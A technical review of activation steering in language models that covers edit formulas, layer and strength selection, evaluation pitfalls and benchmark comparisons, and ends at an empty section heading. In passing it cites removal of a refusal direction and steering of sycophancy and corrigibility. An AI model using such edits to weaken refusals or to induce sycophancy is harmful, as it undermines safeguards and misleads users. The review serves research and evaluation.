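# Activation Editing at Inference: Where It Helps and Harms Language Models, by Type of Task

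## What activation editing is and how an edit is computed

Activation editing changes what a large language model writes by altering its activations, the numbers it computes as it runs. The model's weights, the values it learned in training, stay the same, so the old behaviour returns as soon as the edit stops. Most papers call the technique activation steering. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) introduced one of its simplest forms in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*. They cite a precedent from image generation, where shifting a model's internal state in a particular direction put smiles on the generated faces. Researchers have since applied edits to toxicity, truthfulness, writing style, refusals and, more recently, reasoning.

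### From text to the edit formula

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and predicts one token at a time. It first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (1,600 of them in GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model from 2019), which then passes through a stack of layers. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes each layer as making two additions to the vector. An attention block brings in information from earlier tokens and adds its output to the vector. A feed-forward block, which treats each token separately, then adds its own output. The running total is called the residual stream, and its value for one token at one layer is an activation, written h. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every possible next token.

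Since the stream is a sum, anyone with access to it can add one more term:

h′ = h + α·v

The steering vector v is a fixed list of numbers the same length as h, and the strength α is a single number that multiplies v. A negative α pushes h in the opposite direction. The remaining layers process h′ as they would have processed h. Turner and colleagues compare v to a "virtual bias term", a constant added at that point regardless of the input.

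### Difference in means, step by step

Activation editing then depends on finding a useful v. The best-known way to find one is contrastive activation addition (CAA), which Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) developed on Meta's Llama 2 models in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*.

1. Write pairs of prompts. Each pair repeats the same two-option question with an answer letter at the end. One question, for instance, asks whether the model consents to a change that would make it speak in slang. One prompt ends with the letter that shows the behaviour of interest and the other with the letter that shows its opposite.
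2. Run the model on both prompts and record h at the answer letter, at one chosen layer. The last token is a sensible place to record because, as *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) explains, attention has by then gathered information from the whole prompt.
3. Within each pair, subtract the activation without the behaviour from the activation with it. Average these differences over all the pairs. The average is v.
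4. While the model generates, add α·v at the chosen layer to every token after the user's prompt.

The two prompts in a pair differ only by a letter, so most of their activations cancel when one set is subtracted from the other. Some of the remaining difference comes from the letter itself. Panickssery and colleagues found that activations always separate by whether the token was "A" or "B". If "A" marks the behaviour in half the pairs and "B" marks it in the rest, averaging across pairs should largely cancel this difference too. Averaging hundreds of varied pairs also gives a less noisy vector than using a single pair, such as "Love" minus "Hate", as Turner and colleagues did.

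Pairing the prompts is convenient but not essential. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) expresses the same calculation as one group's average activation minus another's, which also works for unpaired groups, such as harmful and harmless prompts.

Suppose a toy model whose activations hold only two numbers. Over the examples with some property the average activation is (2, 1), and over the examples without it (0, 1). Subtracting gives v = (2, 0): the groups differ in the first number and not in the second. With α = 0.5, a token whose activation is h = (1, 3) becomes

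(1, 3) + 0.5 × (2, 0) = (2, 3).

The second number, which has nothing to do with the property, stays at 3.

Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, prove that setting v to the mean of the pair differences, h₊ − h₋, minimises the average squared distance between the shifted negative activation, h₋ + v, and its positive partner, h₊. This is because the mean is the best constant guess for a varying quantity under squared error. They also compared the mean difference with two other ways of computing v in a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model. One takes the direction along which the pair differences vary most (principal component analysis). The other trains a classifier to tell positive from negative activations and uses its weights as v. The mean difference performed best on multiple-choice tests of all seven behaviours they studied. For corrigibility,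 meaning willingness to accept correction or change, the edited model gave the wanted answer an average probability of 86%, against 64% for principal components and 79% for the classifier.

As Im and Li state, the proof is limited because a vector that is best on average may not suit every input. For example, if three pairs have differences of (4, 0), (3, 0) and (−1, 0), their mean is (2, 0), and adding it moves the third negative example away from its paired positive example. The proof also concerns distances between activations, and a small distance does not guarantee good text.

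### Other things an edit can do to h

Addition shifts every token's activation by the same amount, but several other edits depend on the token's current activation. In the toy example, let u = (1, 0) be v scaled to length one. The dot product u·h measures how much of the property a token carries. For h = (1, 3), it is 1.

*Removing a direction* subtracts the activation's entire component along that direction: h′ = h − (u·h)u, which turns (1, 3) into (0, 3) when u = (1, 0). This formula has no strength setting to tune. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) applies it to a direction associated with refusing requests.

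*Capping a direction* acts only on tokens that fall outside a permitted range. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, use

h′ = h − u·min(u·h − τ, 0),

where τ is the lowest value allowed. With τ = 1.5, the token (1, 3) rises to (1.5, 3), while (4, 3) stays put; the additive edit above would have pushed it on to (5, 3). Their direction separates a model's default assistant manner from the characters it can play. They set τ at the 25th percentile of values seen in ordinary and role-played answers, and found that they had to cap several layers at once (8 of 64 in Qwen 3 32B) to get a useful effect.

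*Editing attention heads* intervenes one stage earlier. The attention block consists of parallel units called heads, each of which produces a small vector that the model maps back into the residual stream. *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023), which aimed to make models more truthful, adds a direction to the output of selected heads, multiplied by α and by the standard deviation of activations along that direction. An α of 5 therefore shifts the output by five standard deviations. Because the map back into the residual stream is linear, the immediate effect there is still to add a fixed vector, though the choice of heads restricts which vector it can be.

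*Adding an SAE feature* changes only where v comes from. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network trained to reconstruct each activation from a few directions in a large set. Each direction is called a feature, and many features correspond to something a person can name. In *Right Token, Right Time*, Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026) measure how much more active each feature is on text with the target behaviour than on neutral text. They keep the few features with the largest difference, add their directions and scale the sum to length one.

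A *gate* turns the edit on or off for each token: h′ = h + m·α·v, where m is 1 or 0. In *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026), the gate is random. Eshraghi and colleagues test two gates that depend on h. One applies the edit to the tokens least aligned with the desired behaviour. The other applies it with a probability based on the current token's shortfall in alignment plus a running average of recent shortfalls, so a long drift leads to more edits than a brief one. A gate could also let α take intermediate values.

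*A learned vector* requires no contrasting examples. The experimenter freezes the model's weights and trains only the entries of v, using gradient descent on a task loss or reinforcement learning on a reward.

*LoReFT* (low-rank linear representation fine-tuning) learns a shift that depends on the activation h. It replaces h's components along a few directions, the rows of a learned matrix R, with values computed from h: h′ = h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh), where W and b are also learned. The rest of h does not change. In *From Weights to Activations*, Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) class this family of methods as optimisation-based steering and put its parameter count near that of LoRA, described below.

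The catalogue keeps growing. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) also lists edits that scale or rotate activations.

### Activation editing beside prompting, LoRA and weight editing

Activation editing is one of several ways to change a model's behaviour. Prompting changes the input. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) trains small matrices whose product is added to the model's weight matrices. Weight editing changes selected weights directly, for example to alter a stored fact.

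| Method | What changes | Cost | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | The input text | No training; a longer input on each call | Text in and out |
| Activation editing | h, while the edit is on | Forward passes for a mean difference; gradients for a learned edit | Internal activations |
| LoRA | Small matrices added to the weights | Training data, gradients and memory | Weights |
| Weight editing | Selected weights, until someone restores them | A calculation for each edit, often with gradients | Weights |

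In many cases, the access column is enough to tell whether activation editing is an option. People who use a model only through a chat window or text interface cannot edit its activations unless the provider allows it, so in practice the method is for developers and users of open-weight models.

Computing a vector takes less compute than fine-tuning, but the advantage is easy to overstate. Panickssery and colleagues needed under five minutes on one GPU to compute a CAA vector, and ten minutes on two GPUs to fine-tune the same 7-billion-parameter model on 1,000 examples. The time for the vector excludes the search for a layer and a strength that work. *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (2026) lists dependence on such choices as one of the method's drawbacks.

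Reversibility is the stronger argument for activation editing. An operator can switch an edit on for one request and off for the next, or vary α, while all users share one copy of the weights. Ostermann and colleagues therefore recommend weight changes where the new behaviour should be global and lasting, and activation edits where it should be temporary or conditional. Their comparison rests on a qualitative reading of earlier papers, and they call the ratings indicative. Activation editing is also less distinct from weight editing than it appears in the table. A constant vector added at every token could become part of a layer's bias, although a gate or a cap could not, because its action depends on h.

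### Why it might work, and why it might disturb other things

The linear representation hypothesis offers an explanation for why adding a constant to a model's activations can change its tone or honesty. It claims that the model already stores concepts as directions in activation space, so moving along a direction gives more of the concept. Word vectors showed similar structure earlier, with king minus queen roughly equal to man minus woman. Ostermann and colleagues argue that editing does not need the hypothesis to hold everywhere, only for approximately linear structure to be common and stable enough to use. Bigelow and colleagues concede that nobody knows precisely why these methods work.

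Some evidence suggests that the directions form during pretraining, the early stage of training in which a model learns only to predict text. Instruction tuning then trains the model to follow instructions and answer as an assistant. Panickssery and colleagues computed vectors in the pretrained Llama 2 7B and added them to its instruction-tuned version, and much of the effect carried over. Lu and colleagues ran the answers of instruction-tuned Gemma 2 27B through the pretrained version and found nearly identical main directions of variation between characters.

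Bigelow and colleagues turn the hypothesis into a quantitative prediction by treating the model as assigning a probability to a concept, such as a persona. They split the log odds of that concept into a prior, which an edit shifts, and the evidence from examples in the prompt. If the concept starts at a probability of 1%, its log odds are about −4.6. An edit that adds 4.6 raises the probability to 50%, and adding 2 more raises it to 88%, so a small increase in strength can have a sudden effect. On five sets of yes-or-no persona questions, their predictions correlated at 0.98 with the held-out behaviour of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

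The same geometry explains why an edit may have side effects, or changes in anything it was not meant to change. Networks represent more features than they have neurons. According to Zhang and colleagues, they do this by representing features as directions that are nearly, but not exactly, at right angles, which is called superposition. If a third concept in the toy model lies along w = (0.6, 0.8), the edit that moves the token from (1, 3) to (2, 3) also raises its measurement on that concept from 3.0 to 3.6. In general, the unwanted change is α(v·w), which grows with the strength α and disappears only when v and w are perpendicular.

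Even when concepts don't overlap, a large α can cause problems by moving h outside the range of activations that the later layers learned to process during training. Eshraghi and colleagues use this argument against editing every token. They argue that many tokens already fit the target, so editing them gains little, while the displacement accumulates over the answer and makes it less fluent.

### Bringing out an ability or supplying one

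An edit that makes a model better at a task may bring out an ability the model already had but was not using, or it may supply one the model lacked. Turner and colleagues had the first possibility in mind when they hypothesised an "elicitation overhang", a stock of abilities that ordinary prompts fail to bring out. Li and colleagues report a result that supports this. In LLaMA 7B, a classifier reading the activations told true answers from false ones more accurately than the model produced true answers, a difference of 40%. But recognising a correct answer may be easier than producing one, so the gap does not prove that the model could have given better answers.

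A constant vector can change which existing computation the later layers carry out, but supplying an ability the model lacks looks much harder. The vector is the same for every problem, so it cannot contain the steps for solving any particular one. Those steps have to come from the model's weights, which the edit doesn't change. The distinction is less clear for learned vectors and LoReFT, because training puts information from the task into them, and LoReFT's shift also varies with the input.

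A practical way to check whether a model already has an ability is to see if the unedited model ever succeeds, either over many attempts or with worked examples in the prompt. Bigelow and colleagues similarly chose datasets of behaviours that they expected a model to match almost perfectly given 128 examples or fewer, so the close fit they report is evidence about abilities the model already had.

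## Choosing the layer, the token positions and the strength

The formula h′ = h + α·v leaves several things open: which activations go into v, which layers and tokens receive it, and how large α should be. A poor choice can make a good vector look useless. No theory gives the right settings in advance, so experimenters search for them, roughly as follows:

1. Collect examples with and without the target behaviour, and set aside separate questions for tuning and for the final test.
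2. Choose which tokens' activations to average, and compute a vector at each candidate layer.
3. Try the vectors at several layers, with a few strengths at each.
4. Try a finer range of strengths at the best layers.
5. Check that the text is still readable, and discard any setting that breaks it.
6. Freeze every setting.
7. Run the frozen edit on the test questions.

### Which activations to average

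*Where Steering Signals Come From* tests how much the source of the vector matters on its own. The experiments keep the edit, the ways of computing v and the search over layers and strengths the same. They vary only the text that the model reads and the positions from which the vector comes. The 20 targets are eleven everyday things to mention (a cat, coffee), seven manners of writing (angry, full of emoji), refusing every question, and answering with readable nonsense. An edited answer to a neutral question, such as "What supports creativity?", counts as a success only if it shows the target and remains readable. These are the average success rates over three instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters:

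| Text the model reads | Vector from the last token | Vector from the average of all tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction and question | 48% | 33% |
| Instruction, question and answer | 25% | 43% |
| Answer alone | 22% | 20% |

Vectors taken from answers alone work worst, even though answers show the behaviour most plainly. The proposed explanation is that the model is about to produce the behaviour at the end of a prompt, whereas after an answer its activations mostly reflect what it has already written. An edit has to start the behaviour, so the activations just before the answer are more useful. Tasks such as giving a word's antonym allow a cleaner test, because the task is complete once the answer appears. On 16 such tasks, vectors taken just before the answer worked far better than vectors averaged over text that included it.

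An activation read before the answer also carries information unrelated to the target, such as the topic of the question. "Tail subtraction", from the same paper, removes some of it. Suppose a prompt asks for sentences about dogs and ends with the unfinished line "During the week, I feel less stressed with my". The experimenter runs the model on the whole prompt, runs it again on only the final question and unfinished line, and subtracts the second activation from the first. Averaging such differences, instead of subtracting ordinary negative examples, raised success from 60% to 86% in Gemma 2 9B and from 35% to 55% in Llama 3.1 8B.

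The question isn't settled. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) found that vectors averaged over the model's response steered better than vectors from the end of the prompt. This may conflict less than it seems with the table above, where averaging over the prompt and answer together came a close second and was slightly ahead in Qwen 2.5 7B. Both sources of vectors are worth trying, but answers without their prompts seem unlikely to work well.

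Which tokens receive the edit is a separate choice. For tasks with a one-word answer, a single edit at the last token of the input can be enough. Longer answers usually get an edit at every generated token, as in CAA, so that the model is less likely to return to its unedited behavior.

### Why searches start in the middle

Editing the middle layers is a compromise between two limitations. In the earliest layers, a token's activation contains little information from the rest of the prompt, so it reflects the word itself more than the tone or intent of the text. In the last layers, little computation remains for an edit to change the direction of the answer, and it mostly makes particular next words more likely.

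A layer that is good for reading a concept can be bad for changing behaviour with it. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) gives some evidence for this from two small models, steered at 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of their depth. Steering worked best at the middle layer and worsened beyond it, while the words that could be read directly off the vector became more relevant with depth and were most relevant at the last layer.

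Early edits can also wear off. In *Stories in Space* (2026), steering at a single layer shifted the activations there, but the shift disappeared a few layers later and the model's behaviour did not change. Steering a range of layers carried the effect through to the output. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) suggests that an earlier edit also leaves the model more computation in which to process the change and perhaps correct it.

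Steering at too early a layer can ruin the text. Sharma, Dlugosz and colleagues (2026), in *Defense-in-Depth for LLMs*, steered four models towards sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs. When they steered at layer 16 or below, every answer was degenerate, meaning repetitive, empty or nearly empty. At layer 18, 48% to 87% of answers were degenerate, and from layer 20 onwards no more than 15% were.

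However, they had set those strengths for layer 20. Each layer adds to the residual stream, so activations tend to get longer with depth, and a push of fixed length is proportionally larger in an early layer. With gentler strengths, shallower layers moved two of the four models more than layer 20 did, although most answers from one of those two hit the length limit. A layer sweep should therefore include several strengths, because a sweep with only one partly measures which layers that strength suits.

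The best layer also depends on the concept. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* warns that using a fixed layer can make steering seem unreliable when a strong edit exists at another layer. To shorten the search, it proposes measuring how well the difference vectors from the end of the prompt align at each layer before any steering, and starting with the layers where they align well.

A narrow peak in a sweep may be noise. *The Psychology of an AI Hacker* (2026) predicted a single best layer near 21 for a "calm" vector applied to a model working on security challenges. Instead, it found average gains of 0.5 to 2.3 percentage points at all five layers tested between 12 and 24, and every interval included zero. Such results give little basis for choosing layer 15 over layer 21.

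### One layer or several

Editing several layers can stop an effect from fading, but each edit changes what the later layers receive. Jiang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Probe-Free Low-Rank Activation Intervention*, use this as an argument for editing only one. Their method, FLORAIN, changes the output of all the attention heads in a single layer. If a is that combined output, the edit is

f(a) = (I + L(a)Rᵀ)a + s,

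where I leaves a as it is, s is a fixed shift, and L(a)Rᵀ is a learned correction that varies with the input. Training moves the edited activations towards a region, shaped like a stretched sphere, that contains the activations of truthful answers. The experimenters chose the layer on validation questions: 11 for Llama 7B, 12 for Llama 3 8B and 14 for Llama 2 13B chat.

FLORAIN scored higher than the Inference-Time Intervention method described earlier, which edits heads spread over many layers, on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to draw out common falsehoods. On a measure combining truth and informativeness, Llama 7B scored 21% unedited, 27% with Inference-Time Intervention and 31% with FLORAIN. Llama 3 8B scored 33%, 36% and 37%, in the same order.

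The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of layers, because FLORAIN also learns a more flexible edit. Although FLORAIN edits only one layer, it shifted next-token probabilities slightly more than the older method did in all three models.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Task-driven Layerwise Additive Activation Intervention*, also edit one layer, for the same reason. They learn a vector Δ from ten examples of a task, such as translating an English word into French, and add it at the last input token. The vector has 4,096 entries, so ten examples could easily overfit it. They therefore minimise

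task loss + γ‖Δ‖₁ + λ Σₕ‖Δₕ‖₂,

where Δₕ is the part of the vector that acts on head h. The γ term pushes individual entries to zero and the λ term pushes whole heads to zero, all within the one layer. With these penalties, exact matches on English to French rose from 50% to 80%, and on synonyms from 31% to 35%. LoRA reached 68% on English to French.

They used the fourth of 32 layers in Llama 3 8B, far from the middle. Learned vectors may allow a wider choice of layer, since training can find a change to the activations that later layers turn into the right answer, even if the concept is not yet readable at that depth. Keeping every vector in the same layer also let them add two together. The sum of the French and antonym vectors gave the French antonym 32% of the time, compared with 55% for a vector trained on the combined task.

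The evidence for editing several layers is better than these two papers suggest, provided the strength is retuned. In *CircuitSteer*, Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues (2026) compared CAA at one layer with CAA at several. They accepted only settings that kept perplexity, a measure of how surprising the text is to a language model, below 1.5 times a baseline. Both versions had an acceptable setting in five combinations of model and task, and the multi-layer version reduced the unwanted behaviour more in four of them. For toxicity in Llama 3.1 8B, the reduction was 0.114 with several layers and 0.090 with one. Neither version had an acceptable setting for sycophancy.

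Editing extra layers without retuning can undo the gain from editing one. Nelwan and Wicaksono (2026), in *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models*, added vectors at up to five layers of two 8-billion-parameter models and tested them on yes-or-no questions about personality traits. On one trait, a desire to create allies, unedited Llama 3 8B gave the target answer a probability of 81%. Editing one well-chosen layer raised it to 90%. Editing a fixed set of three layers left it at 81%, even though the researchers had used the correct answers to choose the set. For this one trait and model, the number of severe fluency losses rose from 30 with three layers to 261 with four and 624 with five.

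Much of this depends on the total strength of the edit. The vectors at Llama's useful middle layers had an average cosine similarity of 0.65, so they pointed in broadly the same direction. If the layers in between leave the earlier edit intact, two vectors of equal length at that angle add up to √(2 + 2 × 0.65) ≈ 1.8 times the length of one. Adding a vector at one of the bottom layers instead had almost no effect.

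Nelwan and Wicaksono also found that the best layers change from one input to the next. Choosing three layers separately for each question raised the same trait to 98%. That selection requires the correct answer, which is unavailable in real use, but a small predictor that uses only the prompt reached 97%. The predictor did less well on the other model, Aya Expanse 8B, where it recovered 65% of the possible gain on average.

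Capping is less likely to edit too strongly because it doesn't change tokens already within the permitted range. This may be why Lu and colleagues could cap so many layers at once. In Llama 3.3 70B, capping 16 adjacent layers gave the best balance of safety and ability. The best layers in both Llama and Qwen were at middle to late depth.

### How the effect changes with strength

As α rises, the target behaviour usually becomes more common, peaks and then falls, while the text gets steadily less fluent. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) finds that the probability of the target concept instead follows an S-shaped curve, which levels off without peaking. The two patterns are compatible because they come from different measures. For example, an answer that repeats "cat" forty times contains the concept many times but would fail any sensible test of writing quality.

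Suppose, with invented numbers, that three increasing strengths produce the target in 30%, 70% and 95% of answers, and that 98%, 85% and 20% of answers stay readable. If the two are independent, the share of answers that are both readable and on target is 29%, then 60%, then 19%. It falls at the highest strength because far fewer answers are readable, even though the target appears more often. Across 50 behaviours, *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) measured an average coherence score of 49 for steered text, against about 88 for prompting.

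The useful range of strengths can be narrow. In *The Psychology of an AI Hacker*, a strength of 0.2 at layer 15 gave the best average result, while 0.4 did worse than no emotional steering. Reversing the vector's sign lowered results by far more than the best setting raised them.

### Why a strength from one model fails in another

A published value of α is hard to interpret without its units. CAA multiplies the raw difference vector by α, Sharma and colleagues first scale their vector to length one, and Inference-Time Intervention expresses α in standard deviations. With the toy vector v = (2, 0) from earlier, α = 0.5 shifts the activation by 1 under the first convention and by 0.5 under the second. The total shift also depends on how many layers are edited. Sharma and colleagues add their vector at three neighbouring layers, so the total can be up to three times the shift at a single layer.

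The same edit strength, even in identical units, can affect two models differently because models differ in how long their activations are and how much disturbance they tolerate. An added vector of length 6 is half as long as an activation of length 12, but only a twentieth as long as one of length 120.

Sharma and colleagues checked this on four models, using the same ten strengths from −6 to 30. They called a setting healthy if at most 20% of its answers were degenerate, and crashed if at least 80% were degenerate under all five methods they tested for handling stored notes about the user.

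| Model | Healthy range | Outside it, or near its edge |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | −2.5 to 2.5 | Crashed at −6 and from 6 upwards |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −2.5 to 2.5 | Too many degenerate answers at −6, and at 6 in three of five conditions; crashed from 20 upwards |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −6 to 30 | No crash at any strength tested |
| Phi-3.5 Mini | −6 to 30 | No crash, but about 90% of answers hit the length limit from 20 upwards |

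A strength of 6 is therefore harmless to Qwen's fluency and fatal to Mistral's, although the two models are about the same size.

### How a crash can look like success

Sharma and colleagues' health check matters most when the aim is to reduce a behavior. An unreadable answer is not sycophantic, toxic or dangerous, so if we only count bad answers, unreadable ones look like improvements. Suppose 60 of 100 answers are sycophantic, and an edit turns half of them and half of the others into gibberish without affecting the rest. The count falls to 30, so the edit appears to have halved sycophancy, but 30 of the 50 readable answers are sycophantic, which is still 60%.

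Steering Llama away from sycophancy at layers 18 to 24 had a similar result. The sycophancy rate seemed to drop, but 5% to 47% of the answers were degenerate and accuracy was only 3% to 15%. The model was answering badly rather than correcting the user.

Their remedy is to remove degenerate answers from the calculation and publish the share removed next to each result. This is better than counting those answers as successes, but the remaining answers may come from easier questions. It helps to compare only the questions with readable answers both before and after the edit, and to recalculate with every degenerate answer counted as wrong.

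Perplexity alone is also not enough for this check, because text stuck in a loop is easy to predict and can have low perplexity. Sharma and colleagues look directly for repeated words and phrases and for answers under 20 characters.

A model can pass the health check and still become less accurate. At a strength of 30, Qwen passed and its sentences were readable, but its average accuracy, as graded by one of the three judge models, fell from 38% to 25%.

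### Freezing the setting before the test

Testing more layers and strengths gives more chances for a lucky result. If an experimenter tries 40 settings and reports the best score on the same questions used to choose the setting, part of that score is luck. In *The Psychology of an AI Hacker*, the gain at layer 15 fell from 3.4 points after three runs with different random seeds to 2.3 after ten.

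Each main score in *Where Steering Signals Come From* is the best result from the whole search, which can inflate it. The paper therefore repeats the central comparison on five random splits, choosing the layers and strength on one set of questions and measuring success on another. Vectors from the end of the prompt still beat vectors averaged over answers alone by 20 to 29 points, depending on the model, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the individual percentages.

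A carefully tuned edit can work almost as well on new questions. *MoRFI* (2026) edits SAE features to reverse changes caused by fine-tuning. Strengths fitted on its development set gave an average gain of 23.0% on that set and 21.2% on the test set. Jiang and colleagues also tested on separate questions, using 326 TruthfulQA questions to train their edit, 82 to tune it and 407 to test it.

Choosing a setting because it shows the expected effect is harder to defend. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* studies models that recover from an edit partway through an answer, and uses the layer in Gemma 2 27B where this happened most often. The paper acknowledges that choosing layers by favourable outcomes can introduce bias. Sharma and colleagues avoided this bias by fixing the layer in advance and setting the range of strengths from the quality of trial answers, without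 looking at the sycophancy scores.

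## Testing whether an edit helped, against prompting and across task types

A frozen edit's score on the test questions means little without something to compare it with. Five comparisons are enough to detect most problems.

| Comparison | What it tells the experimenter |
|---|---|
| The unedited model on the same questions | Whether anything changed |
| A prompting baseline: the unedited model, asked in words for the behaviour | Whether the edit was worth making |
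| A random vector of the same length, at the same layer and strength | Whether the direction matters, or any push would do |
| Benchmarks that have nothing to do with the target | Side effects |
| An out-of-distribution test | Whether the effect depends on the kind of examples that went into the vector |

Braun, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs*, argued for most of these when few papers included them. They objected that researchers tested edits on multiple-choice questions instead of open-ended text, used a different dataset for each method, and often ignored the model's loss of ability or measured it in ways that understated it. They also cited work in which CAA appeared less effective than earlier papers had reported when tested on open-ended text against meaningful baselines. To detect side effects with little compute, they suggested running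 small versions of popular benchmarks with every edit and checking perplexity on good text.

Prompting matters most of the five because it is the obvious alternative. If one sentence in the prompt works equally well, most people have no reason to edit, unless they need an adjustable strength or shorter inputs. But the comparison is fair only if the experimenter puts similar effort into both methods. Trying 40 settings for the edit and a single careless prompt biases the result toward the edit.

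### Twenty-three methods and eleven side effects

Many papers on steering use AxBench, a benchmark that Wu, Arora and colleagues published in 2025. It has 500 target concepts, and the edited model has to work each one into its answers to ordinary instructions. GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, then gives every answer three marks from 0 to 2: C for how clearly the concept appears, I for how well the answer relates to the instruction, and F for fluency. The overall score is their harmonic mean,

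O = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F),

or 0 if any mark is 0. An answer with marks of 2, 1 and 1 scores 1.2, slightly below its ordinary average of 1.33. An answer full of the concept that has nothing to do with the instruction scores 0, whatever its other marks.

AxBench checked its judge against five people, who each marked 30 answers. The judge's marks correlated with theirs at 0.58, and theirs correlated with each other at 0.57. So the judge agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other, which is only moderately well.

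AxBench covers just two side effects, relevance and fluency. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, keep its three marks and add nine more side effects in a suite called SteerScope:

- MMLU, which consists of exam questions from many subjects, and SuperGLUE, a set of eight language-understanding tasks. The score depends on which answer option the model finds most probable.
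- MATH, restricted here to problems of the easiest level. The model writes out a solution, and the final answer must be exactly right.
- IFEval, where a program checks whether the model obeyed explicit instructions.
- TruthfulQA, two measures of social bias, and two measures of jailbreaks and needless refusals.

Three more metrics, which bring the total to 15, measure how well an edit carries over to other languages, how many examples it needs, and how much it depends on the choice of examples.

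Yang and colleagues tested 23 methods on the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Nineteen edit activations, and the other four are two kinds of prompt, LoRA and full fine-tuning. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote 72 pairs of answers for each concept, one answer with the concept and one without. The researchers applied methods that edit a single place at layer 20, and tested most methods with an adjustable strength at 14 strengths.

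To combine the eleven side effects, they take each score's fall relative to the unedited model, divide it by the score's possible range, and average the results:

composite = (1/11) Σ (unedited score − edited score) / range.

Measures where lower is better get the opposite sign. A composite of 0.10 therefore means an average loss of 10% of the range.

On both models, any activation method that expressed the concept more strongly than the main prompting baseline also had a larger composite loss. A-PSR, for example, learns a direction together with a gate that sets the strength for each token, and it acts at every layer. It raised the concept mark by 1.30 out of a possible 2 on the 9B model, with a composite loss of 0.12, and by 1.20 on the 2B model, with a loss of 0.11. Because A-PSR expresses the concept more strongly than the prompt, someone who needs a very strong effect might accept its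 larger loss. Among methods with an adjustable strength, the loss generally grew with the effect.

AxBench's marks alone would have given a different answer. These are changes relative to the unedited 9B model, on 50 text concepts:

| Method | Concept gained | Relevance lost | Fluency lost | Overall gain, English | Overall gain, four other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by a language model | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 1.03 | 0.98 |
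| Fixed one-line prompt | 1.45 | 0.51 | −0.03 | 0.98 | 0.85 |
| A-PSR | 1.41 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1.18 | 1.13 |
| LoReFT | 1.23 | 0.39 | 0.13 | 0.92 | 0.73 |
| LoRA | 0.82 | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| Difference in means | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| SAE feature | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Random vector | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

A-PSR beats both prompts on the overall score, but the composite counts against it because most of its damage falls outside relevance and fluency. The composite is an average loss of 0.12 over eleven measures, or 1.32 in total. The table's losses of 0.20 and 0.10, each out of 2, account for only 0.15 of that total, so the other nine measures must have lost about 0.13 each on average. This estimate is rough because the composite and the table cover different sets of concepts, but the gap between 0.15 and 1.32 is large.

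The two prompts also differ a great deal. The fixed one tells the model to include the concept even where it makes no sense, and the model does so at the expense of answering the question. A paper that compared its edit only with this prompt could report that the edit preserves relevance better than prompting does. A-PSR also relies partly on prompting, since its training uses the same written instruction as the better prompt.

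Weighting eleven side effects equally is arbitrary, so Yang and colleagues drew a million random sets of weights. In 99.9% of them, no method on the 9B model beat the better prompt on both concept and side effects. The figure fell to 92% when the weights were concentrated on a few measures. Someone who cares about only one or two side effects, such as those on mathematics and fluency, therefore has a somewhat better chance of finding an edit that beats the prompt. Individual methods did beat it on particular ability benchmarks. Which methods did the least damage also depended on the benchmark, so a good result on MMLU doesn't establish a good result on MATH or IFEval.

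On the 2B model, a few concept vectors applied at low strength raised MMLU accuracy, which they weren't meant to affect. Reversing the vectors erased the gains or turned them into losses. If any small disturbance helped, reversing them would have helped too, so it's more likely that those concept directions overlap with something useful for exam questions.

The random vector deserves more attention than it usually gets. To make it, the experimenters shuffled the labels "with the concept" and "without it", then computed the difference in means as usual. In a separate run with only 24 labelled examples per concept, the random vector raised the 9B model's overall score by 0.007, and three of the published activation methods did no better. A plain difference in means raised the score by 0.21, A-PSR by 0.91 and each of the two prompts by 1.06, so A-PSR no longer led when it had little data.

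The out-of-distribution test used Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The edits mostly still produced the target concept in these languages, but their side effects grew. Of the 13 methods with a clear enough effect on the 2B model, 11 reduced relevance more in the new languages than in English, and nine reduced fluency more. Difference in means raised the concept score by 0.31 both in English and in the other languages, but its fluency loss rose from 0.26 to 0.58. Braun and colleagues had noted earlier that vectors which work on familiar inputs tend to work on unfamiliar ones too. An out-of-distribution test that measured only the target concept would have supported this without detecting the greater loss of relevance and fluency.

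SteerScope's results may not generalise far. Both models belong to one family. Layer 20 is 77% of the way through the smaller model and 48% of the way through the larger, and using the same layer throughout may suit some methods and concepts badly. Most importantly, it is very easy to ask a model in words to mention an unrelated topic. This favours prompting, so the results provide little evidence about tasks where the right instruction is hard to write.

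### Results by type of task

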